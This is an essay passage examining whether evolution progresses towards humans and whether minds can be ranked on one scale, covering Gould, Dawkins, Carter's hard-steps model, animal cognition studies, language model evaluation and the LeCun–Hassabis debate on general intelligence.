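People have also used the ladder to flatter some humans at the expense of others. In 1799 Charles White, a surgeon in Manchester, published an account of a "regular gradation" that placed white Europeans at the top of humanity and Africans closest to the apes. Like the naturalists who drew evolutionary trees with humans on the trunk, he treated his own group as the standard, so it came first. Dunsworth argues in *To Save Humankind Kill Off the Hero's Journey* that hero stories about human origins still help sustain racist and sexist ideas of human nature.

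The psychologist Nour Kteily and colleagues adapted the March of Progress into a questionnaire in *The Ascent of Man* (2015). Participants moved a slider along the row of figures to show how evolved they thought various groups of people were. In seven studies across three countries, people who placed a group lower on this "Ascent" scale tended to be more hostile towards it. People gave lower ratings immediately after real violence, including the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing.

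No group of people evolves or regresses in a few days, so the change in ratings must have come from feelings about the group. This is good evidence that motives can affect where people place others on the ladder. The motive seems to have been hostility, though, and people who use the picture to insult an enemy may place humans above chimpanzees for different reasons.

### Loyalty and real differences

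People can put humans first without believing that humans are superior. A father who rescues his own child from a fire before saving his neighbour's child doesn't have to think his own is worth more. In the same way, someone may feel a special duty to other humans and accept that chimpanzees would have a similar duty to each other.

Caviola and colleagues tested this by varying the rescuer's species. In one study's scenario, a human or a chimpanzee had to decide whether to feed trapped humans or trapped chimpanzees, all with similar mental capacities. Among participants, 79% said a human rescuer should feed the humans, and 60% said a chimpanzee rescuer should feed the chimpanzees. Many people therefore seem to think that each species may favour its own. But if loyalty to one's own species were the only factor, the two figures should be equal, so the difference suggests that some participants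 also valued humans more.

The next study largely removed loyalty from the rescuer's decision. An Atlan had to save either a human or a Bredlan, a member of a third, equally intelligent species. Most participants, 72%, said the Atlan should flip a coin, while 18% favoured the human and 10% the Bredlan. This slight preference for humans is the clearest sign in the six studies of a belief that humans are worth more regardless of who is choosing. Religious participants were no more likely than others to favour humans in this study.

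Young children already tend to put humans before animals, but much less strongly than adults do, according to research by Wilks and colleagues that Caviola's team cites. Freud was therefore wrong that children lack this attitude, though he was right that it grows. Children could be learning to take pride in their species as they grow up, but they could just as easily be learning which choices adults consider right.

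Some of what people believe about human superiority may also be true. Zell and colleagues make the same point about individuals: the tennis champion Serena Williams would be right to consider herself above average in athleticism. Humans have built telescopes and worked out how species evolve, and no other animal has done either. Someone who says so isn't necessarily being vain. Vanity is more likely to influence the further belief that being better at these things makes humans the highest product of evolution.

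In the experiments, many people still favour humans when the difference in intelligence is removed, so they must value humans for more than intelligence. The experiments are much less able to separate pride from loyalty, because both lead people to favour their own species. Pride probably does more to protect the rank claim than to create it, since people could easily reach that claim through familiarity with humans and real differences in ability. Pride supports the ceiling claim less, because someone can enjoy feeling superior to other animals and still believe that angels are more intelligent than humans.

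## Does evolution have a direction, and has it stopped with humans?

Whether evolution was heading towards humans depends on the history of life, not on why people believe it was, since a belief can be both flattering and true. Biologists agree that natural selection can't work towards a distant goal, but they disagree about whether it still tends to produce more complex or more intelligent creatures.

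The history of life looks like a rise in complexity. Life began with single cells, and the most complex organisms alive today are far more complex than anything that lived two billion years ago. A critic wrote in *The Accidental Creationist* (Beliefnet, 2002) that Stephen Jay Gould had been reluctant to admit this. In *Full House* (1996), Gould accepted that maximum complexity, and perhaps the average, had increased, but he denied that anything had driven the increase.

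### A wall on one side

Gould compared the history of life to a drunkard who leaves a bar and staggers along a pavement, with the wall of the bar on one side and a gutter on the other. He is as likely to lurch toward the wall as toward the gutter, but he always ends up in the gutter because he can't go past the wall.

To see how much of a rise this can produce, suppose 1,000 lineages all start at the lowest possible level of complexity, level 0. At each step, a lineage moves one level up or down with equal probability, except that a lineage at 0 can only go up. After *n* steps, the average level is roughly √(2*n*/π), which is about 8 after 100 steps. By then, the highest lineage is typically at about 34. The lineages would be spread out roughly like this.

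| Level after 100 steps | Number of lineages |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | 729 |
| 11–20 | 236 |
| 21–30 | 33 |
| Above 30 | 2 |

Except at the wall, no lineage was more likely to rise than to fall, including the one that climbed from 0 to 34. Someone who looked only at that top lineage might reasonably ask what had caused its climb. After 400 steps, the average would double to 16 and the highest lineage would be near 69, but the low levels would still hold the most lineages. Without the wall, as many lineages would have gone below 0 as above it, and the average would have stayed at 0. This is a passive trend, a rise that comes from spreading away from a lower limit with no push upwards.

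The simplest possible living thing is something like a bacterium. Gould (1995), in *The Pattern of Life's History*, argued that the most common level of complexity has never changed, because most organisms were bacteria at the start and still are. He added that life consisted only of single-celled creatures for five-sixths of its history, which would be a very slow start for a process driven towards complexity.

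Gould's argument requires only that changes toward simplicity and toward complexity roughly balance, not that natural selection be random. A tapeworm's ancestors lost their gut because an animal that lives in another animal's intestine can absorb food through its skin. Selection made the tapeworm simpler, but in another lineage it might favour an extra organ. Biologists have to check whether such changes balance by studying fossils and living species.

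### How to detect a push

The American biologist Daniel McShea worked out ways to distinguish passive trends from driven ones, in which most lineages tend to move the same way. Both kinds raise the average and the maximum, so a rise in both doesn't show which kind of trend occurred.

One way to test for an upward bias is to check whether the minimum rises. If each step in the calculation went up with a probability of 0.6 instead of 0.5, then after 400 steps even the lowest of the 1,000 lineages would be nearly 20 levels above the wall. With no bias, about 40 lineages would still be at 0. Bacteria are still everywhere, so the minimum for life as a whole hasn't moved. This suggests a passive trend, though it can't rule out an upward bias in some parts of the tree.

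Another test examines a group far from the wall, such as mammals. If the trend is passive, complexity within the group should spread evenly in both directions, because nothing there is close enough to the wall to be blocked. If the trend is driven, the group should have the same long upper tail as all of life.

The most direct test compares ancestors with their descendants. The ancestor has to be well above the minimum complexity, because the descendants of a very simple creature can hardly become simpler. About half the descendants are more complex than the ancestor in a passive trend, and most are in a driven one. Researchers can rarely tell from fossils which species was the ancestor of which, so they usually compare earlier and later members of the same group.

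McShea applied these tests to the backbones of mammals, counting a backbone as more complex if its vertebrae differed more from one another. The results pointed to a passive trend. The minimum complexity stayed the same, and descendants did not tend to have more complex backbones than their ancestors.

Studies of other traits have found different results. In North American fossil mammals, new species were on average about 9% heavier than older species in the same genus, which looks like a bias towards larger bodies. Several groups of crustaceans independently evolved a greater variety of limbs. But horses stayed roughly the same size for their first 35 million years, and later some lineages grew larger while others shrank.

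There are driven trends in particular traits and groups, but no good evidence of a general push towards complexity. Even a driven trend would not show that evolution has an aim. Mammals, for example, may have grown larger because in each generation the larger ones were better at fighting off predators.

McShea also applied his distinction to intelligence. If most primate lineages are under pressure to become more intelligent, we could reasonably expect humans to become more intelligent too. But if the trend is passive, a species as far above the lower limit as ours is about as likely to lose intelligence as to gain it.

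### Progress as Dawkins sees it

In *Human chauvinism* (1997), a review of *Full House*, the biologist Richard Dawkins agreed that there was no reason to expect most lineages to become more complex or brainier, but he thought Gould had attacked the wrong idea of progress. Dawkins defined progress as the tendency of a lineage to become better at its own way of life by accumulating features that work together. The lens, retina and muscles of an eye, for example, could only have come together through a long series of improvements. In this sense, he wrote, adaptive evolution is "indispensably progressive".

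Evolution can produce large improvements when two lineages adapt to each other. Faster cheetahs catch more gazelles, so the surviving gazelles are the faster ones, which in turn favours faster cheetahs. Dawkins calls this an arms race. Over many generations both become much better runners, though the gazelles may be in as much danger as before. An arms race can also favour intelligence if predators and prey, or rivals within a group, gain by outwitting each other.

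An evolutionary arms race does have a kind of direction, which Gould's random walk leaves out, but that direction is local. The speed that helps a cheetah is no use to a mole, and a race ends when one side dies out or when getting faster does more harm than good. By Dawkins's definition, a cave fish that loses its useless eyes may be making progress. His account therefore doesn't support the claim that evolution was heading for humans, and he didn't intend it to.

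Dawkins had earlier complained that Gould was attacking a belief that biologists had given up years before. *Beware of Stephen J. Gould* goes further and accuses Gould of deliberately misrepresenting biologists. The complaint has some force against a book presented as correcting biologists, but less against one written for the public, since even some of the Darwin Day audience in Rome supported the idea of evolutionary progress.

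### Replaying the tape

Gould also made an argument about luck. In *Wonderful Life* (1989), he described the fossils of the Burgess Shale in Canada, which preserve sea animals from about 508 million years ago. Many looked like nothing alive today, and Gould could see no reason why some left descendants and others didn't. One inconspicuous swimmer, *Pikaia*, belonged to the same broad group as the vertebrates. If that group had died out, there would have been no fish, reptiles or people. He concluded that if someone could rewind the history of life and run it again, it would turn out completely differently. Science Musings (1996) quotes the view that humans are here "by the luck of the draw".

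Biologists call this dependence on accidents contingency. Palaeontologists have since found that many of the strange Burgess animals were related to familiar groups such as arthropods, so fewer separate body plans died out than Gould supposed. His point about luck doesn't depend on how many were lost. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, for example, might have missed the Earth if it had arrived an hour later.

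The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris, whose work on the Burgess fossils Gould had praised, drew the opposite conclusion. He stressed convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs all evolved streamlined bodies because water resists every swimmer in the same way. Image-forming eyes have evolved perhaps 40 times. Conway Morris thinks that organisms can survive in only a limited number of ways, and that these will keep evolving. In *Life's Solution* (2003), he argued that something very like us was bound to appear once life began, although he thought that life itself might be extremely rare.

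In 1988 the microbiologist Richard Lenski began an experiment that works like a small-scale replay of the history of life. He started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor and fed them all the same sugar. All twelve became better at growing on it, which supports Conway Morris. But after more than 30,000 generations, only one evolved the ability to feed on citrate, another chemical in the flasks, when oxygen was present. Lenski's team then restarted that population from frozen samples taken at different times. Only the later samples evolved the ability again, so it seems to have depended on mutations that had accumulated earlier by chance, which supports Gould.

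Both men were partly right, and their dispute is mostly about how much of evolution is repeatable. To assess the claim that evolution aims at intelligence, it helps to ask whether intelligence is more like streamlining, which has evolved many times, or more like the ability to feed on citrate, which has evolved rarely.

### Clever animals with different brains

Birds are some of the best evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Crows make tools and solve puzzles, although their last common ancestor with mammals lived about 320 million years ago and probably had a simple brain. Mammals do much of their perceiving and planning with the neocortex, a sheet of neurons in neat layers. Birds have nothing that looks like it. Instead, they have what the neurobiologist Fernando García-Moreno calls "unspecified balls of neurons without landmarks or distinctions" (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence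 Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals*, 2025). Because of this difference, anatomists a century ago assumed that birds acted mostly by reflex.

In the 1960s the neuroanatomist Harvey Karten traced the wiring of pigeon brains and found circuits very similar to those of the mammalian neocortex. Birds and mammals could have inherited these circuits from their common ancestor or evolved them separately.

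Two papers published in Science in 2025 support the view that complex brains evolved separately in birds and mammals. One compared how the pallium, the region that includes the neocortex in mammals, develops in mammals, birds and reptiles. The pallium does broadly equivalent jobs in all three, but its neurons develop differently and use different genes, according to Zientzia.eus' *It has been shown that the brains of birds and mammals evolved*. The other paper catalogued the cell types in the bird brain. According to AlphaGalileo's *Birds Have Developed Complex Brains Independently from Mammals*, birds have kept most of the inhibitory neurons (which quieten other cells) found in other vertebrates, but their excitatory neurons (which pass signals on) have evolved in their own way.

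Both lineages inherited a pallium and a stock of inhibitory neurons, which may have made a clever brain much easier for them to evolve than for a jellyfish. The papers also concern circuits and cells, so they show how birds came to have complex brains but do not measure any bird's intelligence. Octopuses are a more independent case, because their last common ancestor with us was a worm-like animal.

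Brain size has also increased in many lineages. Research published in 2022 on mammals that lived after the asteroid impact found that their bodies at first grew faster than their brains. Over the following 10 million years or so, several groups separately evolved larger brains relative to their bodies. These separate increases are better evidence of a bias toward larger brains than the rise in maximum brain size, which would also occur if sizes changed at random. But brains use a lot of energy, and they can also shrink. If the tiny *Homo floresiensis* descended from *Homo erectus*, as many researchers think, brain size in its lineage fell by more than half.

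All this suggests that natural selection quite often favours better problem-solving, but not that it tends to produce creatures that build telescopes. The astronomer Charles Lineweaver points out that Australia, Madagascar and, for most of the past 60 million years, South America were separate experiments in evolution. None produced a technological species of its own. Their animals had less time to evolve than life as a whole has had, but as much time as African primates had to become human.

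### A tendency without a target

Someone could accept everything Conway Morris says about convergence and still reject the claim that evolution was heading for humans. In the calculation with 1,000 lineages, the highest one finishes between levels 30 and 40 more than nine times out of ten, so someone could confidently predict at the start that some lineage would reach that range. But nothing at the start distinguishes the lineage that will finish highest, and each has only a one in a thousand chance of doing so.

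Perhaps a planet with complex animals will also usually produce a highly intelligent one sooner or later. That animal might be descended from crows or have eight arms, so even if evolution tends to produce intelligence, that doesn't make humans its purpose.

Biology can't test whether God foresaw that humans would evolve. But nothing in the known mechanism of evolution singles out our species, and the more accidents our ancestry involved, the less a general tendency can explain our evolution.

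### Were we a long shot?

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter tried to estimate how likely intelligence was to evolve from when humans appeared. He noted that we arrived about 5 billion years into the Sun's lifetime of roughly 10 billion. He then asked how long intelligence would take to evolve on a typical suitable planet, given unlimited time.

Carter argued that if intelligent life usually took far less than 10 billion years to evolve, we should have appeared much earlier. If it usually took about 10 billion, the match with the Sun's lifetime would be an odd coincidence, since the chemistry of life seemed unconnected to how fast the Sun burns its fuel. He concluded that it usually takes far longer, so most planets become uninhabitable before intelligent life evolves, and observers exist only on the few where it evolves in time.

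The delay could come from what Carter called hard steps. His later paper *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) defines these as essential steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time". Suppose there is one such step, with the same tiny chance of happening each year. On the rare planets where it happens, it is equally likely to happen in any year, so on average it comes halfway through the available time.

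If several hard steps must happen in order, then on planets where they all happen in time, they are evenly spaced on average. With *n* steps, the last comes on average *n*/(*n* + 1) of the way through the available time, which is half for one step, two-thirds for two and five-sixths for five. These averages are the same whether a step has a one in a thousand or a one in a billion chance of happening in time.

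Humans arrived about halfway through the Sun's lifetime, so Carter first estimated that there had been only one or two hard steps. Later models suggested that the Earth will become uninhabitable, at least for land plants, in 1 to 1.9 billion years, long before the Sun runs out of fuel. That would put us 70% to 80% of the way through the available time, which fits a larger number of hard steps.

In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) list the five most popular candidates for hard steps: the origin of life, oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, cells with a nucleus, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. Each seems to have happened only once. They were 0.84 billion years apart on average, and the longest gap was only two or three times the shortest. Carter's model predicts roughly this even spacing.

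Mills and colleagues nevertheless think there may have been no hard steps. An event can look unique because the evidence of other cases has disappeared. Plants and algae can photosynthesize because one of their single-celled ancestors took in a bacterium more than a billion years ago, and biologists long thought this had happened only once. Then they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done the same with a different bacterium, 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with more than 500,000 species of land plants. If it had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know it had existed.

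The first group to evolve an ability can also prevent others from evolving it. Once one group of microbes could produce oxygen well, a newcomer that did it badly would have had little chance. Humans may have had the same effect on their closest relatives, if our ancestors helped drive the Neanderthals to extinction.

Mills and colleagues suggest that humans arrived so late because the Earth was uninhabitable for them until fairly recently in its history. Judging by the highest places where people live permanently, humans need at least 53% to 59% of today's oxygen level, and open fires need about 88%. The atmosphere didn't reliably reach such levels until about 400 million years ago, roughly 91% of the way through the Earth's history. This would explain Carter's coincidence, because living things slowly produced the oxygen that later ones needed.

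Mills and colleagues don't claim to have refuted Carter, and their alternative works only if the rise in oxygen was itself likely. If most planets with photosynthesis never build up enough oxygen for large animals, an improbable step remains, but it is geological instead of biological. Telescopes may eventually help, since oxygen-rich atmospheres should be common on Earth-like planets if they are right and rare if oxygen-releasing photosynthesis is a hard step. For now, both accounts fit the evidence, because we know of only one inhabited planet.

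Neither account supports the claim that evolution aims at humans. If Carter is right, we are the result of several very unlikely events. If Mills and colleagues are right, something like us may have been probable, but they say explicitly that *Homo sapiens* was not inevitable. Carter also rejected the idea of evolution as progress towards humans, calling it "unduly anthropocentric".

### Has human evolution ended?

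Several well-known scientists and broadcasters have said that human evolution is over, or nearly over. Gould said in 2000 that humans hadn't changed biologically in 40,000 or 50,000 years. In 2008 the British geneticist Steve Jones argued that evolution had largely stopped in rich countries, partly because almost all children there now survive to adulthood. David Attenborough gave a similar reason in 2013.

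But natural selection depends on reproduction as well as survival. If every child grows up but some adults have four children and others have none, any genetic variant that increases the number of children can still become more common. Geneticists can also now test Gould's claim about the past using DNA from ancient bones.

Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) conducted the largest study so far, *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. They analysed DNA from 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years, along with 6,438 modern people. A genetic variant can become more common just because its carriers migrated into a region, so the researchers used the genetic similarity between individuals to account for ancestry. They then tested whether the date at which someone lived still helped predict which variants they carried.

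They found 479 places in the genome where selection had almost certainly made a variant more or less common, and they estimate more than 3,800 such episodes in all. The previous record for one study was 21. Some caution is sensible, because they failed to replicate 20 of the 38 signals that earlier studies had reported outside the main immune region. But even the 479 are far more than Gould's claim allows.

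One of the fastest changes was the spread of a variant that greatly increases the risk of coeliac disease, an immune reaction to gluten. It rose from almost nothing to about 20% in 4,000 years. Its advantage of about 4.4% per generation is enough to take a variant from roughly one copy in 1,700 to one in five over about 140 generations. Akbari and colleagues suspect that the variant protected people against some infection.

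Selection also changed direction. A genetic variant that makes people vulnerable to tuberculosis became more common between about 9,000 and 3,000 years ago, reaching 9%, and then fell to 3%. Perhaps it helped against one disease until another became widespread. Neither change made people better overall. Selection of this kind accounted for only about 2% of the change in how common variants were, and most of the rest came from migration, chance and other processes.

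The study's result on intelligence is easy to misread. Many genetic variants each have a tiny statistical association with scores on modern intelligence tests. Taken together, those associated with higher scores became more common over 10,000 years, by an amount equal to 0.74 standard deviations.

This doesn't show that selection favoured intelligence. Nobody took tests or went to school for most of that time, and the variants overlap heavily with those that reduce the risk of diabetes, so selection may have been acting on diet and body fat. The combined score mostly stopped rising about 2,000 years ago, and the researchers found no matching trend in variants linked to brain volume. In Iceland over the past century, selection has worked against variants associated with more years of schooling. This evidence doesn't show a continued climb towards higher intelligence, but the study does show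 that human evolution continued long after the date Gould gave.

### Culture takes over

The more important change may now be in what people learn from one another. Tim Waring and Zachary Wood of the University of Maine propose that culture has become the main force in human evolution (Spalding, 2025, *Humans Are In The Middle Of "A Great Evolutionary Transition"*). They use "cultural evolution" to mean the spread and improvement of skills, technologies and institutions that people inherit by learning. It can solve a problem within years, while natural selection may need thousands of years.

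Waring and Wood's examples include glasses, which make poor eyesight a minor inconvenience, and caesarean sections, which account for about one in three births in the United States. Both deal with problems that once disabled or killed people, and so reduce natural selection for genetic solutions. Waring and Wood expect humans to depend more and more on their groups, until societies work rather like ant colonies.

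The claim about speed is hard to dispute, but culture often causes genetic change instead of replacing it. People in Europe evolved the ability to digest milk as adults only after they started keeping animals for milk. Akbari and colleagues found that selection on immune and metabolic traits intensified in the Bronze Age, when people lived in larger groups and closer to livestock. Surgery can also cause evolution by saving mothers and babies who would otherwise have died in childbirth, which lets the variants that made birth dangerous become more common.

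The comparison with ant colonies is more speculative. Most worker ants leave no offspring, so their genes spread only through the colony, whereas people still have children of their own. Biologists who study major evolutionary transitions, such as single cells joining to form animals, have therefore tended to drop human societies from the list. Waring and Wood are still developing mathematical models to measure how far any such transition has gone.

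They also don't think that cultural evolution makes one society morally better than another, or that it is bound to improve people's lives. But it may matter more than genes for the future of intelligence. It is faster than genetic change and has already produced writing, science and computers, so the fact that human bodies now change slowly doesn't show that nothing will surpass human minds.

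## Can minds be ranked on a single scale with humans at the top?

Even if evolution has no aim, humans could still rank above every other species, so that claim has to be tested separately. Psychologists have compared the intelligence of different species for more than a century, and for much of that time they assumed that species could be ranked on a single scale.

In the 1960s the American psychologist M. E. Bitterman gave goldfish, turtles, pigeons, rats and monkeys the same kinds of learning problem. In one, an animal learned which of two choices brought food, and the experimenter switched the food to the other choice each time the animal caught on. Rats adjusted faster as the switches went on, but goldfish apparently didn't. Bitterman classed each species' performance on each problem as "ratlike" or "fishlike". Turtles, for instance, were ratlike when the choices differed in position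 and fishlike when they differed in appearance. He said this pattern emerges "as we ascend the phyletic scale".

In a 1969 paper subtitled "Why there is no theory in comparative psychology", William Hodos and C. B. G. Campbell argued that the phyletic scale, which ranks animals from lower to higher, was the great chain of being under a newer name. A rat is no higher than a goldfish on an evolutionary tree. Rats also don't descend from goldfish, turtles or pigeons, so arranging the four in a sequence can't show how intelligence evolved.

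Macphail (1987), in *The comparative psychology of intelligence*, accepted both points but thought that comparing distant relatives was still worthwhile. Many psychologists had assumed that all animals learn in the same way, and the obvious way to test that is to compare animals that are as different as possible. Macphail also argued that if one species can solve a wider range of problems than another, it is reasonable to call it more intelligent. This doesn't imply that the less intelligent species is an early version of the other, since the two may have evolved their abilities separately.

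The psychologist Gary Greenberg defended "anagenesis", the idea that evolution brings improvement, and a modified *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature. But living species could represent successive stages of intelligence only if separate lineages added the same abilities in the same order. Macphail considered this possibility only as a supposition.

Macphail concluded from the experiments that nobody had demonstrated any difference in intellect among non-human vertebrates, and that psychologists should assume there was none until somebody did. Bitterman had by then withdrawn his claim that goldfish never improve. Macphail attributed human superiority to an inborn capacity for language. If he was right, the scale has only two steps, with humans above all other vertebrates. But failing to find differences is weak evidence that none exist, especially when it is so hard to make a test equally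 fair to a fish and a monkey.

### The wrong names for a bird's brain

Anatomists had made a similar mistake about brains. Between 1885 and 1908 the German neuroanatomist Ludwig Edinger proposed that vertebrate brains had evolved by adding new parts to old ones, from fish through amphibians and reptiles to mammals and finally humans. He and his followers named the parts after their supposed age, with prefixes such as "palaeo" for the oldest and "neo" for the newest. They considered the neocortex the latest addition and the seat of intelligence. They thought a bird's forebrain consisted almost entirely of basal ganglia, deep structures they associated with instinct.

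Karten's work on pigeon circuits, and later studies of the chemicals and genes in bird brains, showed that most of the supposed basal ganglia are part of the pallium, as the neocortex is. An international group of neuroscientists spent six years working out new names and published them in 2004. The bird's "neostriatum", for example, became the "nidopallium". *Avian brains and a new understanding of vertebrate brain evolution* (Jarvis, Güntürkün, Bruce et al., 2005), by the same group, estimated that the pallium makes up about 75% of a bird's forebrain, much as it does in mammals.

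The old names affected research. According to Jarvis and colleagues, neuroscientists who worked on other animals habitually dismissed findings about birds as irrelevant to mammals. Even if newer brain parts were better, birds might rank above humans, because birds appeared 50 to 100 million years after mammals and one region of their forebrain may be newer than our cortex.

Jarvis and colleagues used behaviour to judge how intelligent birds are. Pigeons can memorise up to 725 visual patterns and tell cubist paintings from impressionist ones. Scrub-jays change how they store food when another bird might steal it. These abilities are impressive, but none of them makes a bird equal to humans overall.

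### Ayumu and the nine students

A young chimpanzee called Ayumu is the most famous example of an animal beating humans at a mental task. In 2007 Sana Inoue and Tetsuro Matsuzawa of Kyoto University reported an experiment in which five numerals appeared on a touchscreen for 210 milliseconds before white squares covered them. Participants then had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Ayumu got about 79% of trials right, and none of the nine humans tested came close. In Live Science's *Chimps Do Numbers Better Than Humans*, Matsuzawa said that many people, "including many biologists", still believed humans were superior to chimpanzees in every cognitive function.

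But Ayumu had practised for many sessions before being compared with humans who hadn't practised. *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* (Silberberg and Kearns, 2009) reports that two people matched him after training on the task. *Humans 1, Chimps 0* (Collins, 2024), a blog post correcting one Collins had written twelve years earlier, describes another experiment in which two trained students did better than Ayumu. It also cites a 2022 review that questioned whether the task measures working memory at all.

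These results undermine the claim that chimpanzees have better memories than we do. They don't show how the two species would compare after equal practice, since only four people had any training and all of them had used numerals since childhood. *Sequence Order in the Range 1 to 19 by Chimpanzees* (Muramatsu and Matsuzawa, 2023), a later study from Kyoto, didn't settle this either. Six chimpanzees trained for more than three years to put numerals up to 19 in order, and one, Pal, learned to order two-digit numerals perfectly. The six humans had no special training and did only the version in which the numerals stayed visible.

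Other animals have a stronger claim to outperform humans at some tasks. Bats, for example, find their way by echoes much better than humans can with any amount of practice.

### An inflated picture of people

Unequal practice made a chimpanzee look better than he was, but the philosopher Cameron Buckner worries about comparisons that make animals look worse than they are. In 2013 he coined the word "anthropofabulation" for the combined mistakes of defining a mental ability in human terms and exaggerating how well humans do by that definition.

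People often remember where they left something without reliving the moment they left it, and their vivid memories are often wrong. Suppose a scrub-jay returns to food it hid days earlier, and a critic denies that it remembers hiding the food because real memory means vividly reliving the event. The critic has made a feature of human memory part of the definition. That definition overrates human memory, and it would exclude much of what people remember.

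It can be fair to ask for more evidence about the jay. If it could find the food by smell, or by searching the same few places every time, a researcher should rule that out before crediting it with a memory of the event. The comparison becomes unfair when she wouldn't ask for the same evidence about a person.

### Testing language models

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, raise related worries about large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots. They distinguish having an ability from showing it. A nervous student may fail an exam on a subject she knows well, and psychologists allow for this when they test people. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers do so much less often when a language model fails. They call this neglect of other possible causes "auxiliary oversight".

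One of their examples is a 2022 study in which people did better than language models on sentences where one clause sits inside another and a verb has to agree with a distant subject. The study reversed Ayumu's experiment, because this time the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Andrew Lampinen added a few worked examples to the models' prompts, the models did as well as the people or better.

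The way researchers test a model can also hide its abilities. They can ask it whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can check which one it treats as more probable. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found that the second method often gives better results, since it tests the model's grammar without also requiring the model to answer a question about it.

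Somebody could use this defence to excuse any failure. Language models did worse at a type of letter puzzle when researchers shuffled the alphabet, and one group concluded that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Another group replied that the shuffled puzzles required counting, which the models of the time were bad at. This reply is convincing only if the models succeed once they have help with counting, or if other independent evidence supports it. Millière and Rathkopf recommend looking inside the model to find out what caused the failure.

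Their other worry, which they call "mechanistic chauvinism", is that people will dismiss a model's success because its method isn't human. Suppose a model learns a method of addition that works for any numbers but isn't the one people use. A critic who says that it can't really add has confused being good at addition with adding like a human. The criticism would be fair if the model had only memorised a long list of sums, because it would fail on any sum that wasn't on the list.

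Millière and Rathkopf think research on machines that learn from human writing has to start with human abilities but shouldn't end there, even though humans are the only undisputed example of a mind that uses language. If the definition of an ability includes having a human brain, no machine can have it, and experiments become pointless. *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2025) also questions evaluating language models on tests made for people. We can usually infer a lot about a person from a high score on a human exam, because we know roughly what else people who pass it can do. We know much less about what else a machine with a high score can do.

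### One scale or many?

These disputes are all about measuring one ability at a time. Ranking whole minds is harder, and some critics think it makes no sense. Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, argued in a 2017 essay, "The Myth of a Superhuman AI", that intelligence isn't a single dimension, so "smarter than humans" is a meaningless phrase. He pointed out that a squirrel can remember where it hid thousands of acorns, which most people couldn't do. In his view, each species has its own mixture of many kinds of thinking.

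The philosopher Stephen Cave objects to the scale because of its history. He traces the idea that the more intelligent should rule from Greek philosophy to colonialism and the eugenics movement, whose supporters used intelligence tests to decide who should have children. That history is a good reason to be suspicious when the people who design a ranking end up at the top. But it doesn't show that the ranking is false, because a concept with an ugly history can still describe something real.

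The usual reply to critics like Kelly draws on intelligence testing. In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Later research has confirmed the pattern many times. For example, people with large vocabularies tend to be better than average at number puzzles and at mentally rotating shapes. A single "general factor" can often account for around 40% of the differences in people's scores. These correlations would be very surprising if human abilities were as separate as Kelly suggests.

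However, the general factor describes differences between people, and it may not apply to differences between species. People who run fast probably also tend to jump further than average, so one could calculate a general factor for athletic ability, but it would not help decide whether a dolphin is more athletic than a falcon.

Some comparative psychologists extend the idea to other species. *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence* (2025) describes and criticises this as part of the field's dominant view, that separate lineages have evolved different amounts of the same "General Intelligence" with very different brains. Psychologists also kept repeating Hodos and Campbell's objection to comparing animals just for the sake of it after the phyletic scale fell out of use, and Brodbeck and Brodbeck (2015) list several of them in *It's just evolution*.

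### LeCun and Hassabis

In December 2025, two of the best-known people in AI argued in public about whether human intelligence is general. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist. He thinks humans are highly specialised and only seem general to themselves, according to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. For example, he said "we suck" at chess because we can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

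Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He agreed that no finite system can be good at everything, but said brains are "extremely general" because, given enough time, memory and data, they could in theory learn anything a computer can compute. He found it amazing that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess at all, let alone build a 747.

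LeCun and three co-authors replied two months later in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They say that what a brain could do with unlimited time and memory is irrelevant, because real brains have little of either and can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems. We don't notice the problems we can't handle because we can't perceive our blind spots. They question whether Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the best chess player in history, is good at chess except in comparison with other people, since an ordinary computer program can easily beat him. They suspect that people equate human intelligence with generality partly out of an "urge for self-flattery".

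People often define generality by what humans can do and then find that humans have it. Humans would fail at nearly all possible problems, but so would every finite mind or machine, because most of those problems are patternless, like memorising an endless list of random digits. That failure therefore can't be used to judge whether humans are more general than squirrels or chess programs. On the problems that the world actually presents, humans clearly are more general. The same person can learn plumbing, chess and Portuguese, while a squirrel can learn none of them and a chess program only one.

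Hassabis's examples also have a weakness, because a ranking of minds is usually supposed to compare individuals, and no individual could build a 747. The aeroplane took thousands of people and centuries of accumulated knowledge, so it is good evidence of what humans can do together.

### Three minds and three abilities

A small example can show what is right in Kelly's argument and what is wrong. Suppose we score minds from 0 to 10 on memory, planning and language, in that order. Mind A scores (9, 2, 5), mind B scores (4, 8, 5) and mind C scores (10, 9, 6). To rank them on one scale, we multiply each score by a weight for how much that ability matters, then add the results.

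| Weights for memory, planning, language | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 16 | 17 | 25 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 25 | 21 | 35 |
| 1, 2, 1 | 18 | 25 | 34 |

A and B can't be ranked until somebody chooses how much weight to give each ability. A ranks higher if memory counts for more than 1.2 times as much as planning, and B ranks higher if it counts for less. Language doesn't affect their order because they score the same on it. Measuring the abilities more accurately wouldn't settle their order, because the disagreement is about how much each ability matters. C ranks above both with any positive weights because it scores higher on every ability.

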